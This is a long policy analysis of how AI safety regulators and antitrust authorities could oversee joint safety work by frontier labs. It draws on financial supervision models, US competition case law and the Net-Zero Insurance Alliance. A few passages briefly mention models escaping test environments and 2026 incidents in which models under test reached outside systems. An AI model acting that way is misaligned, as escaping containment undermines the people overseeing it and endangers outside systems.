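# Coordinating AI safety regulators and competition authorities: lessons from financial supervision

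## What financial supervision, competition law and AI safety oversight each do

Most governments make one authority responsible for stopping an industry from causing harm and another for keeping its firms competing. In artificial intelligence those two jobs now overlap. A safety regulator, meaning here a public authority charged with preventing harm from AI systems (whether or not it yet has binding powers), has reason to want the companies that build the most capable models to talk to one another about accidents, tests and failed safeguards. A competition authority, such as the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, enforces the law against cartels and monopolies, and has reason to worry when close rivals talk at all. Several authorities with different aims have supervised banks, insurers and securities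 firms for decades, and that history is the best available record of how such arrangements turn out.

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At one of these meetings, an engineer might explain how a model got out of its test environment and add that the company will delay its next release by two months while it finds a fix. A safety regulator would correctly see this as a warning that could prevent the same accident at four other labs, while a competition authority would correctly see a company telling its rivals when its next product will ship.

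Two weeks before the signing, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rivals to be allowed to slow AI development together, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation raises barriers that protect incumbents from newcomers, and that an exemption would then let the incumbents coordinate behind those barriers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This is a serious argument because a cartel would ask for roughly that combination of regulation and exemption, although an honest and frightened company would too.

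### Three designs for financial supervision

The most common way to organise financial supervision is by sector: one supervisor for banks, another for insurers, another for securities firms. Some countries assign firms by legal status, so the banking supervisor oversees everything a bank does. Others assign by activity, so a bank that sells life insurance answers to the insurance supervisor for that part of its business. Either version works well while the lines of business stay separate. In the United States, Congress required that separation by law from 1933. Regulators loosened it from 1987, and Congress removed the last of it in 1999, by which time banks were starting to sell financial products of every kind. When the lines of business mix, two supervisors can end up covering the same product, or each can assume that the other is covering it.

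A research note by the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2023) describes a good example. From 2002, Hong Kong's banking supervisor policed banks' securities business on behalf of the securities regulator, using that regulator's rulebook. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, about 43,700 people who had bought Lehman-linked products through 16 banks faced losses of about HK$20 billion. They lodged more than 21,000 complaints, against the banks for mis-selling and against both regulators for letting it happen. A legislative subcommittee held 106 hearings and concluded in 2012 that the arrangement had been "largely ineffective" and that a single regulator should supervise banks' securities business. Eligible investors eventually recovered 86 to 98 per cent of their money.

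An integrated authority removes the boundary between supervisors by putting all financial supervision in one body. Singapore did this in 1984, several Nordic countries followed after banking crises, and Britain (in 2001), Japan, South Korea and Germany did so in the 2000s. Such an authority has to do both prudential supervision, which keeps firms solvent and the system stable, and conduct supervision, which looks at how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Godwin and Schmulow, in *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks*, observe that conduct regulators tend to hire lawyers, who like detailed rules and act after a breach, whereas prudential regulators tend to hire economists, who prefer to give guidance beforehand. When one authority does both jobs, one approach may crowd out the other. Godwin and Schmulow think conduct supervision crowded out prudential supervision in Britain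 before the 2008 crisis.

The third design splits the work by objective. The British scholar Michael Taylor proposed it in 1995, in a pamphlet for a London think tank, the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation, and called it "twin peaks". He wanted one commission for financial stability and another for consumer protection, each covering every kind of financial firm. He argued that banking, securities and insurance had blended so much that having a separate supervisor for each no longer matched the firms they supervised; in 1996 he called the distinctions "increasingly irrelevant". He also argued that the two objectives need separate agencies because they can conflict. A British parliamentary committee later gave the example of a failing bank, where keeping it open may be good for its customers but closing it may be good for stability. An official responsible for both aims will favour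 one, perhaps without noticing. By 2009 Taylor thought that a single agency doing both jobs was likely to do at least one of them badly.

Australia built the first twin-peaks system in 1998, and the Netherlands, Belgium, New Zealand, Britain and South Africa followed, with mixed results. Godwin and Schmulow write that the design is now widely regarded as the best one. But only nine of the 79 jurisdictions in a Bank for International Settlements study, cited by the Hong Kong Legislative Council, had twin peaks, up from five a decade earlier. Another 38 supervised by sector and 23 had an integrated authority. The design's rarity is weak evidence against it, since reorganising is expensive and most countries leave their agencies alone until a crisis. Twin peaks also has drawbacks. When Britain switched in 2013, about 2,000 firms came under two supervisors with two rulebooks, and the system depends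 on the two supervisors talking to each other.

Under every country's system, a large bank answers to more than one authority. In London, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises a bank's capital, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how it sells mortgages. Competition law also prohibits the bank from agreeing mortgage rates with its rivals. Compliance in one area is little evidence of compliance in the others, since a well-capitalised bank can cheat its customers, and two solvent banks with good sales practices can fix prices. Legislators have also given the supervisors themselves duties on competition. The Financial Conduct Authority has a competition objective, and the prudential regulators in Britain and Australia must have regard to competition.

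### Competition law in brief

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Two other provisions cover monopolies and mergers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how the courts apply Section 1 to AI labs. A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model faces little risk under it, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

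Once there is an agreement, the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, judges condemn the agreement without examining its effect on the market. They reserve this rule for agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, which they consider so rarely harmless that examining each one would waste time. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court examines the agreement's purpose and effects and decides whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. There is also a "quick look" for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics. Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court declined to apply it to an output restriction on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules.

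Deciding which benefits count is harder, and much of the argument about AI depends on it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethical code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason tests whether an agreement helps or hurts competition, and that defendants may not use it to argue that competition is itself bad for the public.

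Antitrust specialists disagree about how much joint safety work this ruling affects. Joint safety work here means research, testing, information sharing, standard setting or agreed limits that competing labs undertake to reduce risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of a group of unnamed experts. One thought the engineers' case arguably stops the agencies from weighing safety gains against lost competition, and warned that a court that accepts one value other than competition will soon be asked to consider many more. Most of the group still thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation, preferably with some guidance from the agencies, and very few wanted Congress to write an exemption.

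These positions are closer than they look. If two labs test each other's models and both products become more reliable, customers get something better, which is a benefit to competition in the ordinary sense. Protecting outsiders is harder to justify this way. The owner of a computer network that a runaway model breaks into may never have bought anything from the lab, and an agreement that protects that owner but leaves paying customers worse off looks much more like the engineers' defence.

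Competitors can also break competition law by exchanging information. American courts generally judge an exchange under the rule of reason, and treat it as possible evidence of a hidden agreement on price or output. European law can be stricter. Under Article 101 of the EU treaty, an authority may find an infringement without proving any effect on the market if competitors disclose their future pricing intentions to one another. The risk comes from competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, release dates or capacity plans, which could help rivals coordinate. A description of a technique that defeats a model's safeguards contains little of this information, but a full account of the incident that gives the repaired model's release date contains more.

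Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a federal antitrust case in the United States. The Justice Department can sue and is the only one that can prosecute crimes; the FTC can bring civil cases; state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents; and private parties can sue for damages, which federal law triples. Private parties bring most of the cases. One such suit, described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), accuses four labs of coordinating to slow AI development. This range of plaintiffs limits what cooperation between agencies can achieve. Even if a federal safety regulator and the Justice Department agreed that a certain kind of meeting was harmless, state attorneys general and chatbot subscribers could still sue over it. Fear of liability can therefore deter lawful and useful conduct, an effect lawyers call chilling.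 Felstead points out that this can happen even where the fear has no good basis.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The US federal government has no safety regulator with statutory power over AI developers. Its testing body, long known as CAISI, is a small division of the Commerce Department that examines models by agreement with the labs. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House has lately had the centre's officials report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Financial supervisors would find the reporting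 line the most troubling of these facts, since they put great weight on independence from ministers.

A second federal channel runs through the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines. National security officials are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models to voluntarily give it up to 30 days' access before they release them even to selected partners. The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework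 in August but had not published it a month later.

The signatories of the White House Accord then accepted four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment; an internal team that checks whether those controls work; an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. Large banks arrange their risk controls in much the same way, but they also have a public examiner who can read the reports and order changes. The accord creates no such examiner and no new legal duty, although its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalised industry self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

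The president's signature does not protect the signatories from antitrust law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their buying scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, which only Congress could grant. The Justice Department may well leave the labs' safety meetings alone because it answers to this president, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

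Federal pressure then grew quickly. One day after the signing, the FTC opened an investigation of AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, without specifying its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Within days the Force announced that every AI company must immediately report and remedy safety incidents. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports both the Force's order and the subpoenas but names no statute behind the order,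 so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Congress gave the FTC power over unfair methods of competition and over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so in financial terms it is both a competition authority and a conduct supervisor. Its chairman, Ferguson, now also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which issues instructions on safety. A lab that writes up an accident so that its rivals can learn from it has to consider that the document may reach an agency with an interest in competition, consumer protection and safety. That might lead to well-informed decisions, but it might also lead the lab's lawyers to advise against writing anything down.

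Binding rules come from two American states and from the European Union.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
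| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The two state laws are mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report accidents and tell the truth about both. New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and whose staff are used to confidential files and to firms that answer to several authorities. The office must assess the large developers and report on them every year. The European AI Office has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It is also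 part of the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, so the two officials at the imaginary meeting would work for the same institution. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests models from the leading labs in some depth, but it has no statutory powers and relies on the labs' consent.

### How far frontier AI resembles finance

Finance and frontier AI are similar enough to be worth comparing. Each has a small group of firms whose failures matter far more than anyone else's. The international list of systemically important banks has about thirty members, and there are perhaps half a dozen such AI developers. Having so few firms makes supervision practical, but it also makes collusion practical, since five firms can keep an agreement that fifty could not. In both industries, much of the damage falls on people who took no part in the business. Large banks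 in rich countries lost as much as $4.1 trillion in the crisis of 2007 to 2009, by an International Monetary Fund estimate, and the recessions that followed hurt people who had never held a mortgage-backed bond. Both kinds of firm also show officials things they would never show the public or a competitor, such as a bank's loan book or an unreleased model.

AI safety oversight mostly differs from financial supervision in what it lacks. After the financial crisis, American regulators could raise the minimum capital ratio for banks from 4 to 8.5 per cent, and to 13 per cent for a few of the largest, and defend the figures with decades of data on how loans go bad. The comparable AI record consists largely of incidents that labs disclosed during 2026, in which models under test reached outside systems, and nobody can yet turn those into a number that a lab must meet. International bodies, such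 as the Basel Committee for banks and similar groups for insurance and securities, also write core principles for national financial supervisors. Governments' AI testing institutes have had a network for sharing methods since 2024, but it sets no supervisory standards.

Of the gaps in AI safety oversight, the lack of binding examination powers matters most for competition law. American bank examiners can inspect a bank without its consent and order it to change its practices. CAISI and the British institute need a lab's consent to examine its models. Felstead notes that labs do not violate antitrust law when they hold back a model because a law or regulator requires it. Where no official can require it, labs must either act alone or agree among themselves, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers such agreements.

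## Sorting joint safety work by its competition risk

An official who wants labs to cooperate on safety should first separate the kinds of cooperation, because a court would treat a shared test very differently from a shared release delay. Felstead lists seven kinds: joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of safety methods, pooled computing power, jointly built models, standards and development pauses. Exchange of methods, pooled computing and jointly built models are forms of pooled research and raise much the same legal questions. The list should also include joint refusals to deal, in which labs agree not to serve a customer or buy from a supplier, because labs already have a reason to want such agreements against companies that copy their models.

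Felstead considers four theories that an enforcer could use against labs: agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide the market, and exchanges of information that make any of these easier. Joint refusals raise a fifth theory, the group boycott. He concludes that most joint safety work is unlikely to raise serious concerns and that courts would probably uphold it under the rule of reason. But he does not discuss the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' society, which limits what a judge can count in the labs' favour even under that more lenient test.

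### What the engineers' case rules out

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a society of about 69,000 members whose code barred them from giving prospective clients any figure that would allow price comparison. Clients had to choose an engineer by reputation and could negotiate the fee only afterwards. The government sued in 1972, and the society argued that the rule protected public safety. The trial judge made no finding on whether competition had ever led to unsafe work, because he thought the answer irrelevant. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have made one, and agreed that he did not need to.

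The society therefore lost even though no one showed it was wrong about safety. A group of labs could lose the same way, even with excellent evidence that racing causes accidents.

The Court reasoned that the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so the society had confirmed the harm by defending the ban this way. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people when badly made, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. He wrote that an industry that thinks competition harms the public should take its case to Congress, which had already given partial exemptions to farm cooperatives and insurers.

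Under the opinion, an engineer acting alone may still refuse to quote a price, and a buyer may ignore price altogether. In a footnote, Stevens also accepted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, as long as these had no anticompetitive effect and were secondary to a genuine aim of protecting people. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist declined to join the part of the opinion that they thought went too far.

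Later courts have mostly followed the ruling. The engineers' society, NSPE, notes that the Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2021, when it rejected the claim that limits on college athletes' education-related benefits were essential to amateur sport. In 1993, a federal appeals court was more sympathetic to elite universities that had agreed on how much financial aid to offer each student. It told the trial judge to look harder at the universities' social aims, partly because opening top universities to poorer students could count as widening consumer choice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) warned that courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive conduct, but added that rivals can often cooperate lawfully.

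Based on the engineers' case, officials can ask whether a joint project would still make people safer if the labs went on competing exactly as hard as before. Swapping test results would. If two labs agree to slow down, however, the safety benefit comes from competing less, which is very close to the argument on which the engineers lost.

### Six kinds of joint work

In pooled research, labs exchange methods for controlling models, share computing power for safety work, or build a model together purely to try out evaluation tools. An enforcer could argue that the exchange reveals product plans, or that labs which divide research topics will end up dividing customers too. Felstead gives the example of two labs that avoid duplicating work by agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, which would be plain market allocation. Both theories are weak against research confined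 to safety. Since 1984, federal law has guaranteed that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks that jointly designed attack tests and shared benchmarks would qualify. The statute does not cover market division, limits on distribution, or exchanges about prices or marketing that the research does not need. It protects only people who are making or carrying out a contract, so it may not protect two researchers at different labs who compare notes on the phone.

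A less obvious danger is that joint research can reduce safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, which had worked together on smog controls since the 1950s. It accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing the devices and of delaying their installation. The carmakers settled. A research pool of AI labs could delay safeguards if its members quietly agreed that nobody would adopt an expensive one before the others did. By stopping such an agreement, the competition authority would protect safety as well as competition.

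Cross-lab testing is only slightly riskier. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models, and Felstead reports that one aim was to show that rivals could work together on safety. The labs exchange access and results, and the benefit does not depend on anyone competing less. The plausible competition concern is information exchange, since a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival plans to release and can guess roughly when. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping the testers separate from their own product teams, or by having an outside evaluator run the tests and share only the safety findings.

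Reports on threats and incidents need specific facts to be useful, which makes it harder to strip out competitively sensitive information. One example is adversarial distillation, in which an outsider secretly collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives a think tank's list of what labs could usefully share about it: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour, and scrambled prompts. None of these would help anyone fix prices. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to pool information about building contractors who were cheating them. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

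The usual precautions for information exchange work badly for incident reports. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that tends to favour lighter antitrust enforcement, describes an old safe harbour for health-care surveys. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. Those rules suit a survey of hospital wages, but a warning about a live attack is useless after three months, and an average of five incidents doesn't help an engineer. A better precaution is to leave prices, release dates and customer lists out of the reports, since engineers rarely need them.

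Common safety standards carry a moderate competition risk. Labs agree on a test that models should pass or a safeguard they should have, and the main worry is that established firms can write a standard that their own products meet and a newcomer's does not. In 1982 the Supreme Court held a mechanical engineers' society liable after volunteers on its boiler-code committee, one of whom worked for a leading manufacturer, issued an official letter that made a small rival's safety device look dangerous. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting body could handle AI safety within existing law.

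The competition risk of a joint safety standard depends heavily on who can take part in setting it. ICLE would treat workplace safety and training standards favourably if they are reasonably related to safety, open to all qualified participants on equal terms, and free of any agreement on wages or hiring. Similar conditions would suit AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan for the three labs to set up a standards body without government oversight. Under conditions like these, that plan deserves an early look from a competition authority. Smaller developers and makers of freely downloadable models would want to know whether they can join and vote. A standard must also leave prices out. Felstead points out that labs which agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would probably be committing a per se offence, even if they did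 it to pay for more safety research.

The risk rises sharply when labs agree on whom to refuse. Copying is again the best example, because an old case fits it closely. In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild whose members would not sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court condemned the guild in 1941 and held that, even if the copying was unlawful, it did not justify a boycott. Labs that agreed to cut off every customer suspected of distillation would look a lot like the guild. Each lab can still close an account that breaks its own terms, and it may use a rival's warning when deciding. Since 1985 the Court has mostly reserved the per se rule for boycotts by firms that have market power or control something their rivals need, but the leading labs might meet that condition. A health motive offers little protection. In 1986 the Court ruled against Indiana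 dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, and rejected their claim that they were protecting patients.

Limited releases raise a milder version of this problem. In 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to a group of companies for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. According to an article in ProMarket, Google was in the group, OpenAI was not, and nobody outside knew the criteria. CEI, a free-market think tank, cites antitrust experts who think the coalition risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. That risk looks overstated if Anthropic alone chose the partners, since a firm can generally decide who gets its product. The case would be much stronger if the partners had agreed among themselves to keep a competitor out.

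Agreed limits on release or training carry the highest risk. Felstead works from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails stops work on it and tells the others. They stop work on similar models too, and everyone resumes once the developers have met agreed safety thresholds. He considers four ways to set this up:

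- Each lab pauses by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure, so there is no agreement to attack.
- The labs sign a contract to pause. This risks per se condemnation as an output restriction.
- Each lab makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. Felstead thinks this may still work like an agreed output cut, but that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason.
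- A law or regulator requires the pause. Obeying it breaks no antitrust law.

The engineers' case weakens the auditor version more than Felstead acknowledges. His argument for the rule of reason draws on the 1984 college football decision, but AI labs, unlike sports leagues, have sold their product for years without common rules on when to stop. Even under the rule of reason, a pause that mainly protects people other than the labs' customers would be hard to defend. The labs' best argument would probably be that a short delay to repair a flaw common to several models gave paying customers a better product.

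Some agreements that sound routine belong in this group too. Just Security gives the example of several labs agreeing to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that foreign competitors cannot copy them. In another example, labs agree to give the government more than the 30 days of early access that it requests, so that no lab falls behind by offering more time on its own. Both agreements would probably do some good, but both are agreements among competitors to delay a product. Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill to protect joint work on serious AI risks, labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay but not before sharing information, according to Just Security. In a later article for Lawfare, Felstead says that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to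 the industry and is also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

### How much fear of antitrust deters

If most joint safety work is probably lawful, the labs' complaints about antitrust need explaining. Anthropic made one of the earliest in 2024, when it asked the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. It wrote that clarity would "help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The request shows that Anthropic was uncertain about the law, but not that it gave up a project.

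The 2025 exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems that fear of antitrust scrutiny limits joint safety work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the two labs may have stuck to public models for fear of regulatory scrutiny, and ICLE repeats this guess in its comments to the antitrust agencies. But labs have other reasons to keep an unreleased model away from their closest rival, such as protecting trade secrets.

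The evidence on model copying is better. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect distillation. According to ICLE's summary of the report, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share and indicated that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, has testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Just Security, which quotes him, adds that employees of leading developers often blame their in-house lawyers when they speak off the record. The article's writers have a stake in this because they helped develop the proposal behind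 the Senate bill, but Meserole's testimony is hard to dismiss because it describes a specific conversation that the companies did not have.

The lawyers may have been right, though. The Forum's members were willing to discuss how to spot copying, which the cement case supports, but not what to do about it, which could have led them towards a boycott like the dress designers'. They seem to have stopped about where a careful reading of the law suggests they should. Some of what advocates call chilling is therefore ordinary compliance. Clearer guidance would help only if labs learned something new from it, for example that each may act on a shared warning as long as it decides alone.

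Others think the fear is exaggerated or self-serving. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) treat the labs' call for an exemption as a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts accepted that fear of legal risk might deter some useful work but saw little reason to clutter the law with special exceptions. Felstead himself notes that antitrust investigations are expensive and that agencies do not open them merely because competitors work together. Private plaintiffs are less predictable, as the Scripps News report of a suit over an alleged slowdown suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC made lawyers more nervous by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, although Felstead thinks market-share limits would have made the guidelines' safe harbours little use to labs of this size.

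Cybersecurity offers a rough test of the chilling claim. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. A joint statement did not settle the matter, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption in 2015. According to Just Security, the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain. Just Security gives no figures on whether they then shared more. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that use of the government's main channel for sharing threat data fell steeply between 2020 and 2022, while the exemption was still in force. The comparison is imperfect because that channel runs through the government, but the decline suggests that legal protection alone does not keep companies sharing.

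Fear of antitrust probably narrows and slows joint safety work, mostly where information sharing starts to become joint action. There is little sign that it prevents the ordinary exchange of tests and technical findings, which the labs were already doing under the same law.

### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

In finance, antitrust pressure drove most members out of a climate alliance within months. Eight large European insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021 under United Nations auspices. Members promised to reach net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions across the policies they sold by 2050. The alliance grew to about 30 members, and in January 2023 it published a protocol for setting interim targets, with the first due by the end of July.

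Munich Re left at the end of March. Its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said that insurers had very little room to pursue such goals together without running material antitrust risks, and that the company would pursue its own alone. Zurich left a few days later, saying it wanted to concentrate its resources on helping customers, and Hannover Re followed. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioning whether the alliance was legal and demanding documents. They blamed it for higher insurance and fuel prices. Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz, SCOR and Lloyd's had left by the end of the month, and only two of the eight founders, Aviva and Generali, stayed. No attorney general ever sued, but the alliance dropped its requirement to set targets in July, and the United Nations replaced it with a looser forum in April 2024.

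The legal risk was real. Insurance is one of the industries that Stevens mentioned as partly exempt from the Sherman Act, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, and an agreement to insure fewer oil and coal companies could resemble one. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed 19 states to pursue boycott claims against insurers and reinsurers that had jointly withheld some kinds of cover. The timing of Munich Re's departure, six weeks before the attorneys general wrote, also supports the legal explanation. So does the fact that several of the departing insurers stayed in a sister alliance that set similar targets for their investments, since they were evidently not abandoning climate promises in general.

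Politics explains the timing of the rest. The attorneys general all belonged to one party, and their letter was as much about inflation as about competition. Most of the insurers that left had large American businesses, whereas Aviva and Generali, which stayed, had little to lose there. That pattern fits fear of a lawsuit and fear of hostile state officials equally well. Cost may have mattered too, since a company that left before the end of July avoided publishing a target. But few came back after the alliance dropped the targets, which removed most of the expense and much of the legal risk, perhaps because membership by then brought more trouble than benefit.

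Company statements cannot show how much legal risk and political pressure each contributed to the exits. Antitrust was the easiest reason to give, since it offended neither climate campaigners nor Republican officials. Munich Re seems to have left mostly because of legal risk, while the rush of exits in May looks mostly political, with pressure applied through the threat of document demands and triple damages.

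Two lessons carry over to AI. First, state attorneys general did all this without a court case, so a friendly Justice Department could not have prevented it. Second, the alliance put harmless and risky work in the same body. It helped develop a common method for measuring the emissions linked to insurance policies, which hardly anyone attacked, but it also had shared targets for whom to insure. When critics attacked the targets, members left the whole organisation. Labs would be wise to keep their incident reports and test methods in a body that never discusses release dates or pauses, so that a fight over a pause does not end the other work. The comparison has limits because an insurer could continue its climate plans alone, while a lab that leaves an incident-sharing group stops hearing about other labs' accidents.

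### Which authority should look first

The authority best placed to answer the hardest question about a project should review it first. For research, testing and incident reports, the hardest question is whether rivals need a given detail to be safer. That is a technical question, so a safety regulator can judge it and ask for commercial details to be removed. For standards, the safety regulator should check that a requirement reduces risk, and then the competition authority can check who took part and whom the standard shuts out. Joint refusals and agreed limits should go to the competition authority before the labs agree to anything, because under American criminal antitrust law the agreement is itself the offence, even if nobody carries it out. This changes where a safety regulator can order a pause, because an order leaves the labs nothing to agree on. The US federal government has no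 such regulator, so in the table below the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to fill that role by consent.

| Kind of joint work, from low to high risk | Main competition theory | Strength of the theory in the US | Who should look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled safety research | Information exchange; market allocation if labs divide products as well as topics | Weak | Safety regulator |
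| Cross-lab testing | Information exchange | Weak for public models, moderate for unreleased ones | Safety regulator |
| Threat and incident reports | Information exchange | Weak if purely technical, moderate if they include customers or release dates | Safety regulator |
| Common safety standards | Group boycott, through exclusion of rivals | Moderate; weaker if open and voluntary | Safety regulator, then competition authority |
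| Joint refusal to deal | Group boycott | Strong | Competition authority |
| Agreed limits on release or training | Output restriction | Very strong | Competition authority, unless the safety regulator can order the limit itself |

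## Dividing responsibilities between authorities

Assigning incident reports to a safety regulator and boycotts to a competition authority assumes that the two are separate bodies. A legislator could instead give both jobs to one authority, or let the safety regulator enforce competition law in its own industry alongside the competition authority, an arrangement called concurrency. Financial supervisors have tried versions of all three, and Australia studied the choice most carefully before making it.

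In May 1996 the Australian government asked a committee under the businessman Stan Wallis to review how it regulated finance. *The Wallis Inquiry*, an academic assessment, counts 115 recommendations, nearly all of which the government accepted in September 1997. The committee thought that governments regulate finance for four reasons: firms abuse market power, mislead people, make promises that customers can't check, and can destabilise the whole system when they fail. It wanted a different authority to deal with each. The system, now known as twin peaks, therefore originally had four parts. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulated conduct, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervised the soundness of firms, and the central bank kept the financial system stable. Competition stayed with the general competition authority, the Australian Competition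 and Consumer Commission (ACCC), so that banks would face the same law and the same enforcer as firms in any other industry.

Australian ministers kept the biggest competition decision, whether the largest banks could merge, for themselves. Until 1997 they banned mergers among the country's four largest banks and two largest life insurers. In the ACCC's *Wallis sets future financial system direction*, its then chair, Allan Fels, welcomed the end of that policy but noted that the four banks would still not be allowed to merge with one another.

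The boundary between the central bank's and the ACCC's responsibilities caused trouble within two years. In 2000 the ACCC sued a large bank, alleging that the fees banks charged each other on card payments amounted to price fixing. It dropped the case after the central bank took over the question under its powers over payment systems. A 2003 review of the reforms, quoted in Bright Law's *Financial System Review*, called setting these fees "potentially too operational" for a central bank and suggested giving the job to the ACCC, but the central bank kept it.

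### Four countries with twin peaks

| | Start | Soundness of firms | Conduct | Competition law in finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1998 | APRA, outside the central bank | ASIC | ACCC |
| Netherlands | 2002 to 2004 | Central bank | Authority for the Financial Markets | General competition authority |
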